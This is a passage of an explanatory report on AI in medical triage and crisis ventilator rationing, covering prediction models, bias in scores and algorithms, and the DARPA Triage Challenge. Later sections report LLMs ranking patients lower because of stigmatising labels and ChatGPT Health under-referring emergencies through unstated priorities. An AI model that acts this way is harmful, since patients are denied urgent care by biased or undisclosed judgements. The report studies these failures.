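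These models also predict death rather than how much a patient would benefit from the resource, which is what matters for allocation. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of survival on a ventilator and 80% with an oxygen mask, while another has a 60% chance on a ventilator and none without it. A model that ranks patients by survival would put the first patient ahead, although the ventilator adds 60 percentage points to the second patient's chance and only 10 to the first's. This problem doesn't arise in the 100-patient example because nobody survives without a ventilator. In a real hospital, the team would need to predict each patient's survival both with and without treatment, as in the British liver scheme. Survival without treatment is difficult to learn from the records of hospitals that treated nearly everyone.

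### Evidence from emergency departments

Researchers have tested AI far more often on ordinary triage in emergency departments. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in October. They could pool only four, all of adults, which gave a combined AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration. Results varied a good deal among the four, so the review's estimate for a new setting ranges from 0.80 to 0.92. When a study compared an AI-assisted model with another method on the study's own patients, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.12 higher.

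Those gains are about the size of the gap between the two models in the example. But most people in an emergency department are in no immediate danger, and telling a heart attack from a sprained wrist is easier than ranking a hundred people who are all struggling to breathe. In a crisis, a model could keep its advantage over the usual method or lose most of it.

Ashour and El-Banna warn that a good AUC does not show that a model is better at the cut-offs clinicians use, or that patients fare better. An AUC averages over every possible cut-off, but a hospital with 50 ventilators uses only the one that selects 50 patients. Two models with the same AUC can rank different numbers of survivors among the top 50.

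The review also projected that, for every 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. In normal times that looks like a good trade, because a false alarm takes up some of a doctor's time. During a shortage, a patient flagged by mistake may occupy a bed that someone else needs. The projections rest on assumed conditions, and nobody has yet observed these results in a hospital.

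Fewer results come from working emergency departments. Taylor and colleagues studied departments where nurses used an AI tool to support triage. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026), a summary that rates the evidence as good, reports that nurses using the tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately and that people moved through the department faster. This is better evidence than any AUC calculated from old records, because real nurses had to decide whether to believe the tool. However, faster care can have other causes, such as extra staff. Independent teams should also repeat the work, because *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of a triage product called TriageGO, lists three of the Taylor study's authors at the company Danaher Diagnostics. The tool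 advised nurses about the order of care and refused nobody treatment, so the study supports using AI for decision support in ordinary conditions but provides little evidence about delegating decisions to it in a crisis.

Kim (2025), in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine for triage*, reviewed 27 papers and found no prospective clinical study of AI triage, meaning one that follows patients from the time the tool comes into use. The search covered only papers that discussed ethics or law, so it could easily have missed such studies. Still, most studies in the field ran models on data from patients whom doctors had already treated.

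Older results of that kind can look more impressive than they are. In a 2024 study from the University of California, San Francisco, researchers ran an AI model on the clinical notes from 251,000 emergency visits. Berthold (2024) reported in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* that the model prioritised patients as well as a physician. The researchers judged its answers against the urgency scores that nurses assign to patients on arrival. A model that matched those scores perfectly would repeat the nurses' mistakes and save no more lives than they did.

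The most widely reported result of 2026 concerns diagnosis. In a study in the journal Science, an OpenAI model working from the records of 76 emergency patients reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 50 to 55% for physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gave the higher figure for physicians. That is 51 patients compared with 38 to 42, a real difference but a small sample. Better diagnosis would save lives in an emergency, because a doctor who recognises a dangerous infection early can treat it. But it doesn't settle who should have the last ventilator, since two patients with the same correct diagnosis may have very different chances of benefiting. Skill at diagnosis also doesn't guarantee skill at triage, and OpenAI's consumer product ChatGPT Health has missed emergencies in testing.

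### Why a new disease is the hardest case

All of these models were trained on data from patients with familiar illnesses. Crisis triage is most likely when an unfamiliar illness arrives, so the models' predictions would matter most when they are based on the least relevant data.

On the first day there are no records of the new disease, and records then accumulate more slowly than patients do. If admissions double every week, after four weeks more than half of all patients have arrived in the last seven days, and doctors don't yet know what will happen to most of them. The patients with known outcomes are those who died or recovered quickly, and they aren't typical. A Covid-19 patient may need a ventilator for three weeks or more, so a New York hospital could have gone through the entire simulated rationing crisis before it knew how its first ventilated patients had fared.

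Better treatment can also make a model out of date. In June 2020, RECOVERY, a large British trial, found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days among ventilated Covid-19 patients from about 41% to 29%. By the summer, a model trained on patients from that spring would have overestimated the risk of death. If a drug lowered every patient's risk by the same proportion, the model's ranking would still hold even though its probabilities were wrong. But dexamethasone helped ventilated patients most and showed no benefit for those who didn't need oxygen, so a model that compared patients at different stages of illness could have ranked them wrongly too.

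The most troublesome problem is that triage affects the outcomes used to train the AI. Suppose 100 patients over 75 need ventilators, and half would survive with one and none without. If a hospital puts older people last and ventilates only 20 of them, ten survive, and its records show that 90% of such patients died. A model trained on those records ranks the next group low, they die because they don't get ventilators, and the new data appear to confirm the model. Training only on patients who received a ventilator avoids this error but introduces another, because the staff presumably chose the 20 strongest patients, whose survival rate would make the rest look healthier than they were.

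Withdrawing ventilators does similar damage. If a team removes the machine from anyone who hasn't improved by the fifth day, nobody finds out how many of them would have recovered in the second week. A lottery gives better information, since the winners and losers differ only by luck. The draws that New York and California planned within each priority group would have produced useful data, although no hospital would adopt a lottery for that reason.

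Developers had ways around the shortage of data in 2020. In *What Can COVID-19 Teach Us about Using AI in Pandemics?*, Laudanski, Shea and colleagues (2020) describe training models on related diseases, such as SARS and MERS, and then adjusting them to Covid-19. They note that accuracy depends partly on how closely the earlier disease matches the new one, and nobody knows this at the start of a pandemic. A defender of AI triage could plausibly reply that critical illness looks much the same whatever virus causes it, so a model trained on millions of intensive care patients should work for a new disease. A modern model also has much more data to learn from than one built in 2020. But SOFA was also meant for critical illness in general, and among ventilated Covid-19 patients it predicted outcomes less accurately than age alone.

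Models built for Covid-19 itself have a poor record. In the last update of their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues counted 606 models that forecast who would fall ill or get worse. They rated 545 as having a high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the data or analysis probably made them look more accurate than they were. They rated only 29 as low risk. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults with COVID-19*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) tested 22 models on 411 patients at a London hospital. None predicted death better than the patient's age alone, or deterioration better than oxygen level alone.

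Few hospitals tested such models in practice. Stanford University and the University of Colorado adopted systems to predict which Covid-19 patients would get worse, but according to Laudanski and colleagues, most published models were never tried on live decisions. Perhaps that was fortunate, because the models were poor. They failed mostly because of small, skewed datasets and hasty testing rather than weak algorithms, so more powerful AI alone would not have fixed them. Hospitals would be better prepared next time if they agreed in advance to pool records in a common format. The 4C score suggests what they could achieve. The British team that developed it had a study protocol ready before the pandemic, collected tens of thousands of cases and published within months, though still too late for the spring peak.

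### Speed, and the DARPA Triage Challenge

Intensive care units seldom need a triage decision within seconds. Software can add up a SOFA score instantly, but the laboratory still has to process the blood, and a Californian triage team reassesses patients every three days. Minutes matter much more at the scene of an explosion or a crash. Derek Paley, an aerospace engineer at the University of Maryland, says in Tucker (2026), *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, some patients will live if a medic reaches them within 10 minutes and die otherwise.

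Paley leads RoboScout, the team that won the $1.5 million top prize in the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge in November 2026. The US military's advanced research agency ran the three-year contest. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026) describes how the team's drones and robot dogs search for casualties and use cameras, radar and microphones to estimate injuries, pulse and breathing. Software then places a coloured pin for each casualty on a map on the medics' tablets.

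TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* reports that in the final, pairs of medics worked through simulated disasters with a team's robots, while two medics worked without any for comparison. About 500 volunteers played the wounded, with false injuries and warmed fake blood. In the semi-finals, the teams had 25 minutes for each scene. The scenes included a market struck by a tornado and a night attack on a military base.

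Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) reports that RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* reports that the system also identified three people who seemed stable at first but were deteriorating from internal bleeding. If the first result held up in a real disaster, it would matter far more than any improvement in ranking casualties, because people have to be found before they can be ranked.

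But the robots' advantage lay mainly in searching, and people still decided whom to treat. The contest rules, DARPA (2026), describe a long-term vision in which algorithms identify casualties "for urgent hands-on evaluation by medical personnel". DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* bases half the score on how fast and accurately the machines locate and classify casualties, and 20% on how many of the severely injured the medics treat in time. Another 15% depends on choosing the right people for the first evacuation vehicles, the closest the contest came to rationing. Machines that ran on their own for at least 60% of a scenario earned a bonus, and RoboScout's operators used manual control for almost 40% of each run.

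Volunteers also can't fake a failing pulse, so the organisers tested the measurement of vital signs on people pedalling exercise bikes and on endurance athletes with slow heartbeats. Jeremy Pamplin, who manages the programme, said the teams' models still need testing on data from real trauma patients. Joshua Gaus, a RoboScout engineer, said in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that if robots haven't seen something like an unusual case in training, such as someone half-buried or missing a limb, "they'll miss it".

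DARPA also ran a separate contest for algorithms trained on more than 6,000 real trauma cases. In the final round, the algorithms had to use the first five minutes of care to predict which life-saving procedures a patient might need hours later, and then scale their recommendations to the resources available, according to DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care*. Scaling recommendations to resources is much closer to crisis triage than finding people in rubble is. But a good score would still measure performance on past cases, in which patients had already received the care their doctors chose.

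### Consistency

Inconsistent judgement leads to more deaths even when nobody is biased. Suppose the team at the hospital with 50 ventilators has the better model's ranking but is exhausted, and in effect fills ten of the 50 places at random. The 40 patients chosen by the ranking include about 30 who can survive. The ten chosen at random from everyone left include three or four more. The total is about 33, so filling one place in five at random cancels the whole advantage of the better model.

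That is a good reason to follow a set rule, but the rule needn't come from AI. A fixed formula is just as consistent as a learned model, and a clerk can apply it. LLMs may be less consistent than either, since rewording a case can change the answer. So AI is more consistent than unaided judgement, but not more consistent than the crisis standards that hospitals already have.

Consistency is useful only if the rule is good. A triage team that applied SOFA with perfect consistency to ventilated Covid-19 patients would have saved about as many people as one drawing lots, and hospitals using it would all have made the same error, as they did with the American kidney equation. When teams use their own judgement, some do worse than others, but comparing their results may show which approach works.

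### A view across many hospitals

Software's clearest advantage over a triage team is in deciding where beds, machines and patients should go. Kim concludes from Covid-19 that doctors should keep assessing patients at the front line, while algorithms could help with system-level decisions, such as bed allocation and transfers, where human judgement may not be enough. Laudanski and colleagues describe how localities and countries competed for the same supplies in 2020. With better forecasts, equipment could have gone to places where the outbreak was about to peak.

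In another invented example, a region has 20 spare ventilators and must divide them between two cities before anyone knows which one the outbreak will hit. Each ventilator in the right city gives a 50% chance of survival to one patient who would otherwise die. Splitting the ventilators evenly saves five people on average. Sending them all to the city forecast to be hit saves eight on average if the forecast is right four times out of five. This gain of three lives is nearly as large as the gain from using the better ranking instead of the weaker one, but it takes far fewer machines and nobody has to judge one patient against another.

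When the forecast is wrong, sending all the machines to one city is worse than splitting them evenly, which always saves some patients. This happens one time in five, and the machines then sit idle while patients in the other city die without them. Officials who care about the worst case might hold back a few machines or send them in stages, though that would give up part of the average gain.

Some of the benefit doesn't depend on prediction. Neighbouring hospitals can even out their ventilators with an up-to-date count and a telephone call. Many regions lacked that count in 2020, and a shared database would have been cheaper and more reliable than a forecasting model. Once a region has the count, forecasts become useful for planning where ventilators will be needed the following week.

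An accurate warning saves lives only if someone acts on it. The Canadian company BlueDot used AI to detect the outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019, and Laudanski and colleagues say that decision-makers failed to respond to such alerts or to virologists' earlier warnings. This is the best argument for automating some ventilator transfers. A system that moved ventilators whenever a forecast passed an agreed level would avoid days of hesitation and bargaining. But hospitals would have to agree to this before an emergency, and accept that they might give up machines their own patients need a week later.

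## Would it misjudge some patients more than others?

A model can save more lives in total and still make most of its mistakes about the same group of patients, which average accuracy doesn't reveal. Suppose a model overestimates the risk of death by ten percentage points for one patient in eight and is right about everyone else. Its AUC may still look good, but a hospital using it would keep giving those patients lower priority than they should have.

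A model can misjudge some patients more than others because its inputs are less accurate for them, because it predicts a poor stand-in for what patients need, or because an irrelevant detail in the record changes its output. Researchers have found cases of all three in American medicine.

### Scores that measure some patients badly

The SOFA score rates brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside test that gives up to 5 points for speech, 6 for movement and 4 for opening the eyes. Suppose an alert patient with pneumonia has never been able to speak. She gets 1 point for speech instead of 5, which lowers her total from 15 to 11 and adds 2 points to her SOFA score. If her lungs and other organs account for 6 points, those 2 extra points would move her from the red group to the yellow group under New York's rules, even though her chance of surviving pneumonia is the same with or without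 them.

The Oregon Resource Allocation Advisory Committee's *Request for Public Input* (2023), a consultation paper on the state's triage rules, warns about this penalty and a similar one for kidney disease. SOFA adds points for high creatinine, which is more common among Black Americans because they have higher rates of kidney disease, a disparity the paper attributes to social disadvantage. A patient whose kidneys have worked poorly but steadily for years can get the same points as one whose kidneys have just failed.

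Among 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals, the SOFA score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a separate simulation, adjusting the ranking to match recorded death rates moved 2.3% of Black patients' hospital stays to a higher priority group in a mild shortage and 15.6% in a severe one.

At the same 27 hospitals, a more elaborate score called LAPS2 reduced the problem but didn't remove it. LAPS2 had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for SOFA, and its estimates were closer to the true death rates. But it still overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. A hospital that bought a better predictor and checked only its AUC would have saved more lives but kept some of the bias.

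### The disability complaints of 2020

Some American rationing plans openly put disabled people at a disadvantage. Alabama's 2010 plan listed profound intellectual disability among the grounds for withholding a ventilator. In 2020 disability groups filed complaints about several states' plans with the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces anti-discrimination law for the US health department.

The office resolved the early cases by getting states to change their rules. Alabama withdrew its old plan in April 2020, and Pennsylvania removed a list of specific conditions from its criteria. Tennessee and Utah told hospitals to adjust the SOFA score when a disability would distort it, and not to take away a ventilator a patient had brought from home.

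Disability Rights Oregon and other groups filed a complaint about Oregon's 2018 guidance. The state's health authority accepted that the guidance could perpetuate discrimination by race, age or disability, and dropped it in September 2020, according to the final report of the Oregon Resource Allocation Advisory Committee (2023). To replace it, the authority published principles that December and an interim tool a year later. It then convened the committee, whose clinicians and community representatives met for over a year but could not agree on a rule.

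Human judgement had also failed disabled patients in Oregon. Rogue Valley Times' *How should Oregon decide who gets health care in a crisis?* (2023) describes a disabled woman who went to a hospital in Pendleton at the start of the pandemic, struggling to breathe. The hospital had a ventilator available, but a doctor wanted her to sign a form that would let it refuse her care because she had "a low quality of life". She got the care she needed only after moving to another hospital. The SOFA score has faults, but it does not include quality of life.

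The complaints succeeded because the rules were in writing, so a lawyer could find the offending line and have the state remove it. A learned model has no such line, and removing disability from its inputs may achieve little if a patient's medication, address or earlier admissions still reveal it.

### Predicting the wrong thing

One widely used American program, which chose patients for extra help with complex illnesses, disadvantaged Black patients even though its developers had left race out of its inputs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the program's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

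The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had had equal scores.

The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that care costs more for sicker people. It does, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, largely because Black patients had less access to it. This is label bias, in which a model is trained to predict a substitute for the real target, and the substitute is less accurate for some groups.

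This can happen even when every prediction is correct. In an invented example, each chronic illness requires $3,000 of care a year, and the programme accepts anyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000. Xavier gets all the care he needs. Yvonne can't take time off work for appointments, so she gets three-quarters of the care she needs.

| Chronic illnesses | Xavier's costs | Yvonne's costs | Who qualifies |
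|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9,000 | $6,750 | Neither |
| 4 | $12,000 | $9,000 | Xavier |
| 5 | $15,000 | $11,250 | Both |

Yvonne needs five illnesses to qualify and Xavier needs four. More data on costs would not help her, since the model already predicts her costs perfectly. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost rather than cost alone, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

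Emergency triage uses stand-ins for medical need other than predicted spending. Developers often train or judge a model on the urgency scores that nurses gave past patients, as the San Francisco researchers did. At one American hospital, Black patients who arrived with a fever had about 40% lower odds than white patients of getting the more urgent of two ratings, after adjustment for temperature, blood pressure and other factors. A model that copied such ratings would copy that difference too. The five-year horizon in the British liver score is a related mistake.

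### One detail in the record

LLMs can also go wrong because they read the words that staff use about patients. In October 2026, several outlets reported that a single label could push patients down the queue. Those reports were based on *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, a paper by Jarrett and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine.

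UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a release from the Texas medical centre where Jarrett works, describes the method. The team took emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts, and paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. The team then asked three open-source LLMs which of the two should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the patient who later deteriorated well above chance. The researchers then added details to the records and asked again.

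*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor description did some harm in every model and every dataset. Both percentages are the worst results, and the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

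Wording also mattered. The team compared neutral phrases such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with stigmatising ones such as "17 visits in the past 12 months", and the stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The two phrases in a pair don't always describe the same medical situation, as with "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". But a doctor would probably see heroin use that day as a reason for more concern, so it is hard to justify a model that moves the patient down.

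A hospital could easily miss this fault, because the same tendency pushes the model towards the right answer when the frequent visitor is the patient who stays stable. The model's overall accuracy might therefore hardly change, while most of its errors affect people with a psychiatric history or many past visits.

In the Texas study, adding a patient's race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect, but other studies have found bias. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined LLM triage across combinations of sex and race and found widespread bias, although the LLMs handled missing or unfamiliar data better than conventional models did. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 details about patients, each in a positive and a negative version, and also reports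 discrimination. The Texas study has the advantage of checking the models' choices against what happened to real patients. However, it covered two academic hospitals and three models, and it compared patients in pairs rather than ranking a full waiting room.

Human staff do much the same to patients they call "frequent flyers", and the researchers suggest that the models picked up the stigma from clinical language. If so, an LLM that reads doctors' notes would still be influenced by doctors' prejudices, even when it makes the decision alone.

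### What the ventilator rules did to different groups

A hospital that removed all these faults would still have to choose a rule, and every rule in use favours some groups. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*, a preprint by Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), tested six rules on the records of 3,707 ventilated admissions in Rochester, New York. About a third of the patients had Covid-19. The simulation drew patients in pairs and, when there was one ventilator for every two patients, used each rule to choose which of the two got it. It assumed that anyone without a ventilator died.

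Three of the rules show the range:

| Rule | Survivors per 1,000 patients | Black patients given a ventilator | Hispanic patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 363 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest SOFA score first | 380 | 52% | 55% | 50% |
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 392 | 60% | 65% | 47% |

New York's colour groups saved about 376 per thousand, only 13 more than the lottery, probably because 86% of the patients scored 7 or less. Both patients in most pairs therefore fell into the same group, and the rule drew lots between them. Colorado's rule, which adds points for chronic illness, and a similar rule with age as a tie-breaker did better than New York's but worse than age alone. The differences would probably have been larger if the rules had ranked all the patients together, since choosing within pairs limits what any ranking can gain.

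Allocating ventilators by age saved the most lives and gained 3,408 life-years per thousand patients over the lottery, compared with 416 for New York's groups. It gave more ventilators to Black and Hispanic patients because they were younger on average, 56 and 53 compared with 64 for white patients. Those gains came from giving fewer ventilators to older patients of every race.

The SOFA rules did not disadvantage Black patients in Rochester, where white patients had slightly higher scores on average, but they did in Chicago. *Protocols for Scarce Resources Draw on Ethical Principles, Empirical Data* (2021) describes an earlier simulation, by Bhavani, Parker and colleagues, of 998 ventilated Covid-19 patients, about a third of them Black, a third Hispanic and a third white. Prioritizing the youngest again saved more lives than SOFA alone, which saved more than a lottery. But Black patients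 were less likely to survive under the rules that used SOFA, while survival rates were equal under the lottery.

The same score therefore helped Black patients slightly in one city and harmed them in another, where the mix of illnesses was different. A developer can't certify a triage model as fair once and sell it everywhere. Each hospital would need to test it on its own patients, and hospitals in poorer countries may not have the records to do so.

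### Accurate predictions of unequal chances

A hospital can check whether a prediction is biased against a disadvantaged group by comparing survival among patients with the same score. If Black patients with a score of 9 survive more often than white patients with that score, the score is biased against Black patients. If they survive equally often, any difference in average rank reflects a real difference in chances of survival rather than bias, and better data won't remove it.

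Suppose two neighbourhoods share 100 ventilators, and each has 100 patients who will die without one. On a ventilator, each patient has either an 80% or a 40% chance of survival. Sixty patients in Northside have the higher chance, but only 40 do in Southside, where more people have untreated diabetes. An accurate model puts those 100 patients first. A biased model wrongly rates ten of the 40 Southside patients at 40%, and their ventilators go to Northside patients whose chance really is 40%.

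| Method | Ventilators to Northside and Southside | Northside survivors | Southside survivors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking | 70 and 30 | 52 | 24 | 76 |
| Accurate ranking | 60 and 40 | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Half to each, best chances first | 50 and 50 | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Lottery among all patients | 50 and 50 on average | 32 | 28 | 60 |

Correcting the biased model saves eight more people in Southside and four more overall, so anyone who wants to save lives should support it. Dividing the ventilators equally saves four more people in Southside than the corrected model does, but eight fewer in Northside. More accurate predictions can't show whether that is worth doing. A lottery saves fewer people in Southside than the accurate ranking does, even though it looks like the most equal method.

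CIDRAP's *Twice as many Black COVID patients deemed lowest priority*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports a similar result from a simulation based on the records of 498 intensive care patients. A priority score put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest-priority group, compared with 8.1% of others. When only the highest-priority group got ventilators, excess deaths were 43.9% among Black patients and 28.6% among the rest. In the simulation, a lottery caused more deaths overall without improving racial equity.

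The score's AUC was about the same for every racial group, at 0.79. That is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, because each group's AUC measures only how well the score ranks patients within that group. The score could still overestimate every Black patient's risk by the same amount. The patient numbers were also small, with 12 Black patients in the lowest group.

Herington and colleagues conclude that people worried about racial discrimination in triage have to weigh equal survival rates against saving as many people as possible in each group. Oregon's consultation paper proposed a compromise called "equitable chances", a lottery weighted towards people from disadvantaged areas. For example, suppose three patients, each with at least a 90% chance of survival, need a ventilator and only two are available. Two of the patients get 25% extra weight for living in disadvantaged areas. An unweighted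 lottery would give each patient a 67% chance of a ventilator. The extra weight raises those two patients' chances to about 70% and lowers the third's to about 60%.

The weighted lottery leads to few extra deaths, since all three patients are likely to survive if treated. But it judges disadvantage by address, and some people in poor areas are well off. Of the 16 committee members who recommended specific criteria, 11 wanted some priority for disadvantaged patients. Two strongly opposed the weighted lottery, and some members argued that it was too late to correct for society's prejudices at the bedside. Treating Southside's diabetes before the emergency would close the gap without taking a ventilator from anyone.

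### Is a model easier to correct than a doctor?

Supporters of algorithms can fairly reply to much of this evidence that clinicians are biased too, and that researchers found the software's faults because they could test it. Jarrett and colleagues could show an LLM the same patient twice with one phrase changed. A nurse would remember the first version and could not reasonably be asked to make 221,556 comparisons.

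Some evidence suggests that bias is easier to correct in software than in doctors. Changing what the cost software predicted removed most of its racial bias, and the American kidney network restored the waiting time that Black patients had lost. Retraining every doctor who underestimates Black patients' needs would be far harder. Oregon's consultation paper says that training and better procedures can help limit clinicians' bias, but it cites no trial showing how much.

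Software can also help expose human bias. When researchers programmed the standard American triage criteria into an algorithm and compared its ratings with nurses', they found racial and ethnic disparities at every site. The disparities were greatest among patients the algorithm rated lower risk but nurses rated more urgent. Among stable patients, nurses seem to have been more likely to give white patients a higher priority than the criteria called for. A hospital could run this kind of check without letting the algorithm decide anything.

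Of the 16 members of Oregon's committee who recommended criteria, 14 nevertheless chose a clinical team's judgement of each patient's chance of survival, and only two chose SOFA. The members knew that doctors could be biased. But according to the consultation paper, clinicians predict well when a patient's chance is above 90% or below 10%. Its proposal therefore used their judgement only to identify those patients and treated everyone in between as equal, which also limits the harm that bias can do.

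Auditing a model for bias is hardest during a health emergency. The simulated New York crisis covered 674 patients. If 16% of them were Black, as in Rochester, that would be about 108 people, and any measured difference in death rates between them and the other patients would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A serious bias could go unnoticed until the crisis was over. Even then, an audit could not check the decisions to refuse a ventilator, which may include the model's most harmful errors.

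Hospitals would therefore have to do most of the testing beforehand, on patients who all received treatment, and repeat it whenever they changed the model or an unfamiliar disease arrived. They would also need to record which groups their patients belong to. Since January 2023, Oregon has required hospitals to record the race, disability, language and housing status of each patient in a triage decision, along with the priority the patient got and what happened afterwards. The rule applies whether a person or a program sets the priority, and the records make the decisions of either easier to check.

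## Whose values would the machine apply?

Even if a triage model were accurate, and equally accurate for every group, someone would still have to decide how to act on its forecasts. Suppose a patient has a 12% chance of having an emergency. Whether that is enough to send him to hospital depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone who turns out to be fine. A system that makes the decision needs that comparison too, and the forecast doesn't provide it.

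### How likely is likely enough?

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels well. A doctor could send him to an emergency department unnecessarily, or keep him at home and leave an emergency untreated. The cost ratio is how many times worse the second mistake is than the first.

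Call the cost ratio r and the chance of an emergency p, and let an unnecessary visit cost 1. Referring the patient is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is 1 − p. Keeping him at home is a mistake with probability p and costs r when it happens, so its average cost is p × r. Referral is the better choice once p × r exceeds 1 − p, which happens when p passes this threshold:

p* = 1/(1 + r)

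A doctor with a ratio of 1 should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 50%. A ratio of 5 lowers the threshold to 16.7%, and a ratio of 10 lowers it to 9.1%. If the former smoker's chance is 12%, a doctor with a ratio of 5 keeps him at home and a doctor with a ratio of 10 refers him, even though they agree about his condition.

Hospital protocols for strokes, sepsis and heart attacks already accept many false alarms to miss few real cases. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio of false alarms to missed cases is right everywhere, since different ratios could be reasonable for a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent. But any system that answers yes or no has some ratio built in, whether or not anyone chose it.

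### When the beds run out

The formula assumes that the hospital has room for everyone it wants to admit. In a shortage, admitting one patient means refusing another, and the cost ratio loses most of its influence.

Suppose one patient has a 40% chance of needing a bed to survive and another has a 30% chance. With a ratio of 5, both are well above the threshold, so both get beds in normal times. If only one bed is left, giving it to the first patient leaves a 30% chance of a missed emergency, and giving it to the second leaves a 40% chance. The first patient should get the bed whether the ratio is 1, 5 or 100.

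The same happens on a larger scale when a hospital has 20 beds and fills them from the top of the list. If the twentieth patient has a 30% chance of needing a bed, the hospital's threshold is 30%. The shortage has therefore set the ratio at about 2.3, even if the hospital's written policy is a ratio of 10.

Who is admitted then depends on whether one patient's death would be a greater loss than another's, which is a different value judgement. The second patient would get the bed if her death counted as at least about a third worse than the first patient's, perhaps because she is younger and the hospital counts years of life. So a model with a sensible cost ratio for ordinary triage could still choose badly, or at least unexpectedly, between two patients who both need the last ventilator. Researchers have tested language models on both kinds of judgement.

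### Why ChatGPT Health missed half the emergencies

In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than patients needed in 51.6% of emergencies. It told patients with conditions such as impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within a day or two. The obvious explanation was that it didn't recognise how ill they were.

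Yamin and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reanalyzed the same cases. Their main analysis covers 576 written case descriptions, 64 of them emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies while wrongly referring about 10% of the other patients. The team then asked GPT-5-mini, the small model that reportedly powered the product, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek to estimate each patient's chance of needing emergency care.

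The models the researchers compared most closely ranked the patients very well, with AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99, so GPT-5-mini's own estimates contained the information needed to catch most of the emergencies. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that much of the product's failure reflected an unstated preference against referring people rather than medical ignorance.

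The researchers add two caveats. First, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than it could have caught using GPT-5-mini's estimates at the same rate of false alarms. No single weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms can explain that gap, and the product may not have followed one consistent rule. Second, the researchers could not rerun the product itself, because OpenAI has withdrawn the version that Ramaswamy's team tested and never disclosed its hidden instructions or settings.

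The test was also narrow, because each medical case came in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Its 64 emergencies appear to be only four medical situations. A larger analysis used 1,248 descriptions and counted cases as emergencies even when doctors were unsure whether the patient needed a hospital at once. The models ranked those patients somewhat less well, with AUCs from 0.88 to 0.94, and safety instructions led GPT-5-mini to catch roughly 30% more emergencies. The pattern held, but all of these patients were invented. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that such tools should be judged by how they perform in actual triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

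### Finding a model's unstated priorities

Yamin and colleagues tested what cost ratio a model applies when it isn't given one. They asked the model about each patient twice, in separate conversations, once only for the probability of an emergency and once only for a yes or no on going to hospital. If a model refers patients whose probability it estimates at 20% but not those at 15%, its threshold is around 17%, which the formula converts to a cost ratio of about 5. Real answers are less consistent, so the researchers fitted a curve to all 1,248 cases and took the threshold that best reproduced the model's decisions. A single threshold generally reproduced 80 to 100% of them.

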